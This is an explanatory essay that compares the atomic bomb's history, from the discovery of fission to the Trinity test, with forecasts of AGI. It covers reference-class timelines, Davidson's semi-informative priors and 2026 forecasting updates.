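# The atomic bomb timeline as an analogy for AGI, in forecasts and in calls for a Manhattan Project

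## How the atomic bomb was made, and why people compare AGI with it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Companies and researchers define it differently, and a forecast can shift by years depending on the definition. People who forecast AGI, and people who want a government to build it, often compare it with the atomic bomb. Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, in December 1938. American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test they named Trinity. The bomb came six years and seven months after the discovery of fission, a very short time for a technology that reshaped world politics.

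*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), explains why the case is useful for thinking about technologies that might change the world, including AI. Physicists knew from the start that a bomb would matter enormously, so historians can study how they planned for it. The record is unusually full, and all five major powers of the Second World War made some attempt at a bomb, so readers can compare what worked with what failed. Ord cautioned against relying too heavily on this one case. He compared the history to one traveller's account of "a nearby land" rather than a map, and recommended also studying radar, the space race and the slower, more scattered progress of semiconductors.

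### Fission, chain reactions and the two bomb materials

An atom has a nucleus of protons and neutrons, with electrons around it. The number of protons determines which element it is, so every uranium atom has 92. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Uranium-238, with 146 neutrons, makes up more than 99 per cent of natural uranium. Uranium-235 has three fewer neutrons and makes up about 0.7 per cent.

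Fission happens when a neutron strikes a heavy nucleus and splits it into two lighter ones. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission when they bombarded uranium with neutrons and detected barium, an element little more than half as heavy. The fragments together weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the lost mass is released as energy. *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), a short official history from the US Department of Energy, credits Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch with working out that the energy was far too large to come from any process then known. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without recognising it. Enrico Fermi's group in Italy thought it had made new, heavier elements.

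Splitting one nucleus releases too little energy to be useful. A bomb has to split about a million billion billion (10²⁴) of them, which a chain reaction makes possible. Each fission in uranium releases neutrons, usually two, that can split more nuclei. If every fission leads to two more, the number of fissions doubles at each step (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). After 80 doublings it passes 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium-235. Reactor operators hold this process steady and draw heat from it, whereas in a bomb it runs unchecked.

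Uranium-238 cannot sustain such a reaction, so a uranium bomb needs uranium-235 in concentrated form. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so engineers can separate them only by using their slight difference in mass. One method is to push uranium gas through a barrier again and again, since the lighter molecules pass through a little more readily. According to F. G. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), a longer history from the same department, one mass spectrometer of 1940, a laboratory instrument that sorts atoms by weight, would have needed 27,000 years to separate a single gram of uranium-235.

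Plutonium offered a way round this. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it decays into neptunium, which decays into plutonium, an element that barely exists in nature. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified plutonium in February 1941 and had shown by May that its isotope plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely as uranium-235 to undergo fission. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can separate them by ordinary methods. A reactor running on natural uranium could therefore turn the common isotope into bomb material. Such a reactor needs a moderator, a substance like graphite or heavy water that slows the neutrons so that they cause more fissions.

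Critical mass is the smallest amount of material in which a chain reaction keeps itself going. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit another nucleus. A bomb therefore holds its material below the critical point until detonation, then pushes it past that point very fast. For the uranium bomb, designers fired one piece into another down a gun barrel. That method was too slow for plutonium, because impurities in the metal would have set off the reaction early and wasted most of the plutonium. The designers instead had to surround the plutonium with explosives that squeezed it from all sides at once, which is called implosion. Trinity was a test of the plutonium design. The Americans were confident enough in the uranium design to drop the bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 without first testing the complete weapon.

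### From Szilard's idea to the Trinity test

The idea of a chain reaction is older than the discovery of fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Nazi Germany for London, thought of it in 1933, soon after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the prospect of atomic power. Szilard reasoned that an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed could release energy on an industrial scale. He knew of no such element, so he went looking for one. He applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. His idea is usually dated to September 1933, although Ord mentions some dispute over the exact day and over whether Szilard already had in mind a reaction that multiplies or only one that sustains itself.

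When news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each saw within about a week that it might make a chain reaction possible. Joliot-Curie's team published measurements that spring showing that uranium released enough neutrons for one, and by the end of April the German war office had a secret project. On 2 August Albert Einstein, with Szilard's help, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt to urge American support for uranium research. An economist friend of the president delivered the letter in October. Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee, and in February 1940 the government made its first payment for the work, $6,000.

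Nobody had yet shown that a bomb could be small enough to carry. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, had published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass. Then, around February 1940, Frisch asked Rudolf Peierls, a fellow refugee at the University of Birmingham, what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235. They put rough numbers into a formula that Peierls had published the previous autumn and got about 600 grams. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, by the physicist Cameron Reed (2025), gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, more than 70 times their answer. The error hardly affected the practical conclusion, because an aircraft of the day could carry 46 kilograms of uranium but not 44 tons.

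In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told the British government that such a bomb could match 1,000 tons of dynamite and would be "practically irresistible". They wrote that the only uncertainty was the critical size, which rested on unconfirmed theory. They also pointed out that the relevant physics was already in print, so German scientists might well have had the same idea. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995*, the Bodleian Libraries' catalogue entry for Peierls's papers on the subject, also dates the memorandum to March 1940.

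Britain responded by forming a committee of physicists codenamed MAUD. The M.A.U.D. Committee (1941) completed its report on the use of uranium for a bomb in July 1941. Its members put the critical mass at ten kilograms and thought a bomb could be ready in about two years, but the first one took four. An American panel under the physicist Arthur Compton had studied the same problem in May. It considered only slow neutrons, which would not have produced a proper explosion, but it correctly expected no bomb before 1945.

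Accounts differ on how the British report led the US government to act. Ord writes that Lyman Briggs, the head of the Uranium Committee, filed his copy away, and that the American scientists learned of its contents only when the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. Gosling writes that Briggs's superiors, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, received the report on 14 July 1941 and acted on it at once. Both accounts can be true, since Bush could have had the report while the laboratories did not. Bush briefed Roosevelt in October, and Roosevelt approved building a bomb in January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

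The table gives the time from each milestone to the Trinity test, to the nearest month.

| Date | Event | Time to Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Szilard thinks of the neutron chain reaction | 11 years 10 months |
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission in uranium | 6 years 7 months |
| 2 August 1939 | Einstein writes to Roosevelt | 5 years 11 months |
| 21 October 1939 | The Uranium Committee meets for the first time | 5 years 9 months |
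| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum | 5 years 4 months |
| 24 February 1941 | Seaborg's group identifies plutonium | 4 years 5 months |
| July 1941 | The MAUD Committee reports that a bomb is feasible | 4 years |
| 19 January 1942 | Roosevelt approves work towards a bomb | 3 years 6 months |
| 17 September 1942 | Leslie Groves takes command of the project | 2 years 10 months |
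| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team runs the first self-sustaining chain reaction | 2 years 7 months |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity test | – |

How long the bomb took depends on whether the count starts with Szilard, who had the principle, or with Groves, an Army engineer who had built the Pentagon and had the money and authority to turn the principle into a weapon. Starting with Szilard gives an answer about four times as long, and there is a reasonable case for either.

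### What the United States spent, and when

Ord uses "US programme" for all American work on the bomb from 1939 to 1945 and divides it into three periods. For about half a year the government gave no serious support. For the next three years it gave minor support and spent $15 million. For the last three years it gave major support and spent about $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much. Ord calls only this last period the Manhattan Project.

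These numbers are rounded. By Ord's own dates, the opening period ran from January to October 1939, which is closer to nine months than to six, and each of the other two lasted a little under three years. The line between minor and major support is also debatable. Ord draws it at September 1942, when Groves took over and secured top priority for scarce materials. Gosling thinks the essential pieces were in place by January 1942, when the project had Roosevelt's approval, funds, a direct line to the White House and an agreement in principle to bring in the Army. By that spring, in his account, the project had plenty of money but was short of time. A fully committed government needed three and a half years to build a bomb by Gosling's reading, and two years and ten months by Ord's.

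Estimates of the total cost also vary. Ord counts $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, including $76 million for refitting bombers and training their crews, while Fehner and Gosling give $2.2 billion by the end of the war. By either count, spending was heavily concentrated in a short period. About half the money was spent in 1944, when spending peaked at around 0.4 per cent of US GDP.

Most of the Manhattan Project's budget paid for factories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Army separated uranium-235, took 60 per cent of the budget, and the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State took 20 per cent. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, took 4 per cent. The project employed about 125,000 people in June 1944, but working conditions were bad and turnover was high, so about half a million people worked on it in all.

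The money sped up the work fairly directly. In May 1942 the scientists in charge had four possible methods of producing bomb material and could not tell which would work, so they recommended pursuing all four at once. That November they dropped the centrifuge and chose to build full-scale plants for the other three without building trial versions first. The chemical company DuPont warned that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible only if everything went well, and thought the odds were low. On 1 December 1942, Groves told DuPont to begin design and construction anyway. The next afternoon, Fermi's reactor in Chicago started up and gave the first proof that a chain reaction worked.

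Other governments started from the same discovery but made much less progress. Britain led on theory for a while but could not spare the industrial capacity in wartime. German physicists relied on a faulty measurement of graphite and concluded that it would not work as a moderator. Their reactor work therefore depended on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, more than ten years after the discovery of fission and with a great deal of help from spies inside the American project. Britain followed in 1952. The American interval of six years and seven months is the shortest of several, and the United States spent the most.

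### Three ways of using the comparison

People who compare AGI with the atomic bomb usually have one of three questions in mind, and each concerns a different part of the bomb's history.

Some people use the bomb's timeline as evidence of how long AGI might take once the key ideas exist. Ord, for example, describes the path from Szilard's idea to the bomb as "a quick transition from disreputable science fiction to transformative technology". He expects that experts may be just as dismissive of other transformative technologies shortly before they arrive.

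Others ask how suddenly AGI might arrive. The atomic bomb used an explosive millions of times as powerful as TNT by weight, which looks like the clearest case of a technology leaping ahead of its past trend. In 2014, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts examined how large the leap was and on which measures it appears.

The last group looks to the years from 1942 to 1945 to learn how to build AGI faster. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress, recommended that Congress set up and fund a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

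## What the bomb's six and a half years can say about a date for AGI

The atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. If AI has already had a comparable discovery, AGI may be only a few years away. Anyone who reasons like this has to identify the event in AI that matches fission, and has to assume that a year of AI research produces about as much progress as a year of work on the bomb did. They also have to assume that the American project was typical, which is the weakest part of the argument.

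### Which event in AI corresponds to fission

There are at least five candidates. The table adds the fission-to-bomb interval, six years and seven months, to each of them.

| Event in AI | Date | Date plus 6 years 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting where AI began as a field | 1956 | Early 1963 |
| AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 2012 | 2019 |
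| The transformer, the network design behind most language models | June 2017 | January 2024 |
| OpenAI's scaling-law paper, which measured how a language model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow | January 2020 | August 2026 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | June 2029 |

The five dates span 66 years. By December 2026 four of them had passed without AGI, so applying the rule to any of those four events would have given a wrong forecast. The rule could still prove right for ChatGPT, but only because that date is still to come, which is a poor reason for choosing ChatGPT.

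The candidate starting points also differ in kind. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop proposed to work from the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" (quoted in Tom Davidson, 2021, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*). They had a goal but no mechanism, so the workshop looks more like Szilard's 1933 idea of a chain reaction than like the discovery of fission. Szilard's idea came 11 years and 10 months before Trinity. Adding that interval to 1956 gives 1968, and AGI did not arrive then either.

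ChatGPT was a product rather than a scientific finding, and it mainly affected investors, governments and the public. Its nearest counterpart may be Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, which would put AGI in October 2028. If the nearest counterpart is instead Groves's appointment, after which money was no longer the obstacle, AGI was due in September 2025. The scaling-law paper may be the closest match to the discovery of fission, because it gave researchers quantities to measure and a reason to spend money. But it predicts a model's error, and a forecaster still has to decide what level of error would amount to AGI.

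Even for the bomb, people could identify the key discovery only afterwards. Fermi's group split uranium in 1934 without realising it. That same year, the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might be breaking apart, but Ord notes that she offered no proof and had little influence. Measured from the first fission in a laboratory, the bomb took about 11 years instead of six and a half. AI researchers may likewise have already made their decisive discovery without recognising it, or they may not have made it yet.

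### Why calendar years mislead

When Groves took command in September 1942, 57 per cent of the time between the discovery of fission and the bomb had passed, but the US government had spent less than 1 per cent of the bomb's eventual $1.83 billion cost. It had spent about $5 million a year during the three years of minor support, and at that rate it would have needed more than 360 years to spend the full amount.

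That figure is only illustrative, because a slow project would probably have found cheaper methods. The Americans gave up on centrifuges during the war, for example, but small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union got them to work afterwards. Ord estimates that the improved centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other ways of separating isotopes. Still, a physicist in 1942 could have learned almost nothing about the bomb's arrival in 1945 by extrapolating from the first three years of American progress.

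Spending is also an imperfect measure of effort. Scientific work accounted for only 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, and Ord argues that no country could have found many more elite scientists during the war at any price. So spending grew more than a hundredfold, but the number of physicists grew much less.

Whether most of the effort came before or after September 1942 depends on the unit. Nearly all the dollars were spent after that date, but about 11 of the 18 doublings of total spending, starting from the government's first $6,000, came before it. Doublings are the better unit for someone who has no idea whether a project will need a million dollars or a billion, because each doubling is then about equally likely to be the one that reaches the amount needed.

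Effort in AI has changed far more than a hundredfold. Davidson estimates that the price of computation fell by a factor of a hundred billion between 1956 and 2020. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11 per cent a year over the two decades before his report. Spending on computation for the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. Adding 79 months to a date in either the late 1950s or the 2020s treats a year of AI research as equal in both periods, even though the research was very different.

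### The bomb as one case among many

A more careful forecaster would treat the bomb as one member of a reference class, the set of past cases used to make a starting estimate. Forecasters usually make that estimate with a hazard rate, the chance per year that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. The simplest way to estimate the rate is to divide the number of successes by the number of years of trying.

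The bomb alone gives one success in 6.5 years, or about 15 per cent a year. Fusion power, electricity from joining light nuclei together, is another ambitious project based on nuclear physics, and researchers have worked on it for some 75 years without producing a commercial power station. Adding this one case gives one success in 81.5 years, or about 1.2 per cent a year, which is less than a twelfth of the first estimate.

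An estimate that changes so much was never reliable. If the yearly chance of success was constant, a single success after six and a half years is compatible with a chance of anything from under 0.5 per cent to more than 40 per cent a year, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

One can also get a lower figure from the Second World War alone. Ord calls the five wartime efforts "something of a natural experiment", and only the American one succeeded before the war ended. The table uses his dates, rounded to the nearest half-year.

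| Programme | Counted from | Counted to | Years | Position at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Discovery of fission | Summer 1945 | 6.5 | Two working bomb designs |
| Germany | April 1939 | Spring 1945 | 6 | A reactor close to a self-sustaining reaction |
| Soviet Union | 1939 | Summer 1945 | 6 | A small programme, revived in 1943 after two years at low priority |
| Britain | 1940 | 1943 | 3.5 | Merged into the American project |
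| Japan | 1941 | Summer 1945 | 4 | About 100 researchers, short of uranium |

That makes one success in 26 programme-years, or roughly 4 per cent a year. The doubtful entries do not change the rate much. Counting Britain to the end of the war lowers it to 3.6 per cent. Ending Germany's count in 1942, when it gave up on a bomb, and leaving out the Soviet Union's two idle years raises it to 4.8 per cent.

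The years after 1945 matter more. The Soviet and British efforts had not failed when the war ended, and both countries eventually built a bomb. Extending the count to include their successes in 1949 and 1952 gives three successes in about 38 years, or 8 per cent a year. But the later successes were not independent of the first. Soviet spies probably saved their country a year or two, and after Hiroshima every government knew that a bomb was possible, so none risked paying for something that could not work.

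The five programmes also show how much the timing depended on avoiding mistakes. The Soviet physicists assumed that a reactor needed an even mixture of uranium and moderator. They correctly calculated that such a reactor would not run on natural uranium, and put reactors aside until spies brought better information in 1943. In July 1939, Szilard had already found the right arrangement, which was lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice. The Germans mostly used layers and did not try a lattice until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

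Germany had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. Its physicists had worked out the use of plutonium by July 1940. In April 1942 they got a reactor to produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. The Americans kept to slow neutrons for two years, until British scientists corrected them. Ord thinks individuals may have moved the date of a working bomb by a year or more. With a few different people in charge, the Americans could easily have taken eight years, and the war would have ended before they had a bomb.

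A good argument for using the short American interval is that the date when AGI first exists depends on the fastest project, wherever it is, so the slower programmes don't matter. The two hazard rates are consistent. On average, four of the five programmes were running at any time, and four programmes that each have about a 4 per cent chance a year have a combined chance of roughly 15 per cent. The higher rate describes the world from 1939 to 1945, when several governments were at work and one was spending without much limit, while the lower rate describes a single programme picked at random. A forecaster who applies 15 per cent to AGI is assuming a similar field of competitors.

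### How fame and success distort the sample

The bomb comes to mind because it worked and was built quickly. Any list of how long technologies took leaves out those that have not arrived, because they have no completion date. Only one of the five wartime programmes finished before the war ended. Averaging over finished programmes therefore gives 6.5 years and leaves out the 19.5 years of work by the other four.

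Among successful projects, the famous ones are also a biased sample, because a project with one site, one director and a visible explosion makes a better story than decades of small improvements by thousands of engineers. The other cases that Ord recommends studying, such as radar and the sequencing of the human genome, all succeeded, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate. They are still sensible choices for his purpose, which was to find lessons on how to run a project.

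Fusion power introduces the opposite bias, since people remember it because it has taken so long. Reviewers suggested several alternatives to Davidson, including a class of extremely hard ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, predicting the future, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Almost all of these except the moon flight have failed. A forecaster who is free to choose the class can get nearly any rate, which is a reason to use several classes and to say in advance why each is relevant.

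### Davidson's prior from several reference classes

Davidson did this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2021. He asked what probability of AGI by 2036 someone should give if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since received only yearly figures on AI research effort and the news that AGI does not exist yet. The answer is a prior, a starting probability that can be revised in light of other evidence. By AGI, Davidson meant software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. The condition on cost makes his target harder to reach than many others.

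Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating an event's chance from its record so far. If something has failed to happen in n trials, the rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance on the next. By the start of 2021, AI researchers had tried for 64 years without producing AGI, so the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the following year and 20 per cent for the 16 years to 2036. Davidson rejected this result because the same rule would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance in the first year of research and 91 per cent within ten years, and ambitious projects almost never succeed that quickly.

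His own formula has room for initial scepticism:

chance on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the first-trial probability, the chance of success a reasonable person would have assigned to the first year of work, and n is the number of failed trials. The term v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, and Davidson usually sets it to 1. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364 after 64 failed years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4 per cent.

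The bomb's rate of 15 per cent a year, held constant from 1956, would have left only a one in 44,000 chance of no AGI by the end of 2020, so that rate cannot have applied to AI throughout. Davidson's formula treats the rate as uncertain and lowers it with each year of failure. If the rate starts at the bomb's 1/6.5, it falls to 1/70.5, or about 1.4 per cent a year, after 64 years without AGI, and the formula gives a 19 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. That estimate depends far more on those 64 years than on the bomb.

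To choose a first-trial probability, Davidson used four reference classes. The one he trusted most consists of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successful examples, with a median completion time of 75 years, and drew estimates from 1/300 to 1/50, making the lower one conservative because he knew he had listed only successes. His other classes mostly served to cap the answer:

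- Scientists were trying to build about ten transformative technologies in 2020. Davidson expected fewer than one of them to arrive every 20 years, which suggested a first-trial probability below 1/100.
- Technologies that transform work and society are very rare. Assuming two in all of history, and allowing for faster progress in modern times, he got a limit of 1/130.
- Mathematicians settle a notable open conjecture with a chance of about 1/170 a year. The data here were the best of the four, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

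He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure.

None of these classes depends on the bomb. It would fit best among the ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build, but one case of six and a half years can hardly shift a median of 75 years, whether or not it is already among the 11. Davidson found it hard to justify any first-trial probability above 1/50. The bomb's six and a half years would give 1/6.5, which is more than seven times as high.

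Davidson also ran versions of the model that don't measure trials in calendar years. In one, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, and in another it is a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation used to train a system. Because both were growing fast, many more trials would fit into the years to 2036. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4 per cent to 8 per cent with researcher-years and to 15 per cent with computation. After weighting all the versions, and setting aside 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI cannot be built, he arrived at about 8 per cent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 per cent.

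The starting date matters much less in this model than in the comparison with fission. Davidson dates the first digital computer to 1945, and a brain's worth of computing power first became affordable in 2000. Moving the start from 1945 to 2000 makes the date predicted by the fission analogy 55 years later. In this model, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same change raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.1 to 4.8 per cent, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few more decades of failure.

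A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's report, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" of AGI as a clear-cut event with its own probability. The objection has some force, because nobody in January 1939 had any chance of finishing a bomb that year. Reactors, isotope plants and plutonium all had to come first. Davidson tested versions of his model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These versions gave much lower chances in the early decades but later came within a factor of two of his main model, because by 2020 an ignorant observer could not rule out that only one step was left.

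More important for a reader in 2026, Davidson deliberately left out evidence of what AI systems can do. His imaginary forecaster is isolated and never sees it, and he acknowledged that some people consider it the most important evidence.

### Forecasts from 2026 that look at AI directly

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies almost entirely on that kind of evidence. Its best-known publication is the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Its authors then considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. The group has revised its forecasts several times since.

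One milestone in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had added new ways of estimating the date, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, but their forecasts hardly changed (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

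They changed a great deal in November. The research organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and had guessed that AI caused around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at less than 4 per cent.

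All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is at least as demanding a milestone as AGI.

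Most of their methods extrapolate recent trends in AI's judgement about research, in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, and in how much AI speeds up the staff. These extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. None of these methods uses the bomb or any other past technology. One of them, a simple model by Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep improving its own software without more hardware. This need not contradict his 2021 estimate of 8 per cent, because he deliberately left AI's capabilities out of it.

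Direct evidence also has drawbacks. The November forecast relies heavily on one estimate with a wide margin of error, and Lifland and colleagues could not settle why their earlier model had gone wrong. A forecast that changes by a year or more in three months may well change again. But forecasters can at least revise it in response to what happens, whereas the six years and seven months between the discovery of fission and the bomb will stay the same whatever AI companies do.

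A starting estimate from history can still have a large influence on the result. Suppose one forecaster starts with the bomb's 15 per cent a year and another with the 1.2 per cent that includes fusion. Their chances of AGI within three years are then 39 per cent and under 4 per cent. Suppose also, for illustration, that recent progress in AI is 20 times as likely if AGI is within three years as if it is further off. After taking that progress into account, the first forecaster is at 93 per cent and the second at 43 per cent. The gap between them has widened from about 35 percentage points to 50, and all of it comes from whether fusion was included in the sample.

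Dates from the two approaches can agree by accident. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). That range includes June 2029, the date given by adding the bomb's interval to the release of ChatGPT. The match is no evidence for either method, because adding the same interval to AlexNet gives 2019 and adding it to the Dartmouth workshop gives 1963.

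The recent record favours forecasters who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Eighteen months is a short test, and it covers progress towards AGI rather than the arrival of AGI.

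## Experts who dismissed atomic energy, and what that shows about AGI

One argument from the bomb's history is that an AI researcher's confident dismissal of AGI as impossible or remote should carry little weight. Leading physicists dismissed atomic energy, and within ten years one of them had built a reactor. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) half-jokingly applies a rule from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, which says that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he calls it impossible, he is very probably wrong.

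### Rutherford and Szilard in 1933

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting atoms at a scientific meeting in Leicester. The next day's *Times*, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported that he called the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to it for power "was talking moonshine". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in the journal *Nature*, also uses the word "moonshine" but predicts that the neutron will be a very powerful research tool.

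Rutherford was talking about firing protons at atoms. A proton that hit a nucleus could release more energy than it carried, but on average experimenters put in more energy than they got out. Europhysics News (2011) notes that his remark was true of single reactions and that only a chain reaction would make it false. Backreaction calls the remark perfectly reasonable in context.

That defence works for the wording in the *Times*. But according to a 1939 biography, Rutherford made the broader claim that scientists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale. That was wrong, since a reactor was producing electricity by 1951. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin offers another explanation, that Rutherford saw that a terrible weapon might be possible and deliberately played down the prospect.

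This speech prompted Szilard's idea of a chain reaction. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that the idea came to him as he crossed Southampton Row, but he dated this only to "about the time of" the meeting. The exact date of 12 September comes from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, whose opening appears in Powell's *Chapter 1 Moonshine*. According to BBC's *A Point of View*, Szilard told the story twice, with slightly different details. The popular claim that he answered Rutherford within a day may be true, but it is more precise than his own account.

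Szilard was also a long way from a source of energy. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas in England", though he might in Russia. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), writes that leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable, and that they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. A government that had backed Szilard against Rutherford in 1934 might have spent heavily on beryllium without getting a source of energy.

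### Fermi in 1939

Fermi's doubts are a better test, because they came after the discovery of fission. By one account Weart cites, he estimated the size of the hole a kilogram of uranium would make in Manhattan. He soon decided that such an explosion would never happen, because a splitting nucleus seemed unlikely to release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. He replied "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him to keep fission research secret.

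*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to the 2025 book on the dangers of AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts an exchange between Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when Rabi asked what he meant, he said 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

The supplement treats "Nuts!" as a gut reaction and raises the question of what physical argument Fermi could have had. Weart supplies one, that nobody had yet measured how many neutrons each fission released. Fermi set out to measure this. By 24 February a news release quoted him as saying that a chain reaction was certainly a possibility. By mid-March he and Szilard, with their colleagues at Columbia University, had estimated about two neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which made a chain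 reaction look just possible.

Doubts about a bomb lasted longer. Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the atom, strongly doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, and Joliot-Curie's team expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons. They pictured bombs made from tons of natural uranium, which Weart points out would not have worked. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, even Szilard thought nuclear power would cost too much when he heard of fission, though he already feared atomic bombs.

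### What Yudkowsky and Russell conclude

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used these cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to argue against waiting for a clear sign that AGI was close before working on its safety. He wrote that a fire alarm mainly makes it socially acceptable to leave the building. In a 1968 experiment, psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires, and five of the eight groups of three did nothing. Yudkowsky expected the signs of AGI to remain as easy to ignore as the smoke, because people would always be able to dispute them.

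Yudkowsky claims that major technologies often look decades away, even to the people building them, a few years before they arrive. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. According to Yudkowsky, Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. That figure matches the 10 per cent Fermi gave Rabi, but Yudkowsky leaves out how soon Fermi took the possibility seriously. He adds that a year later Fermi still thought nuclear power was fifty years away, if it was possible at all, but says he has lost the citation. He uses Rutherford to show how experts mistake the difficulty of using today's tools for the difficulty of the goal. He describes Rutherford as dismissing energy from fission, but nobody knew about fission in 1933, when Rutherford spoke.

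Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how to do something feels much the same two years before success as fifty years before, so an expert's sense of distance is weak evidence of the real distance. People outside the leading project, he adds, know even less. He does not conclude that AGI is near, and he accepts that people also called flight decades away when it was decades away. He thinks confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead, and that safety research should start anyway.

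His evidence from AI is stronger than his evidence from physics. In a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two AI conferences in 2015, one group estimated that it would take 121 years for machines to have an even chance of being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Another group, asked a similar question about every task, estimated 44 years. A forecast that changes by 77 years with the wording of the question cannot contain much information about AGI.

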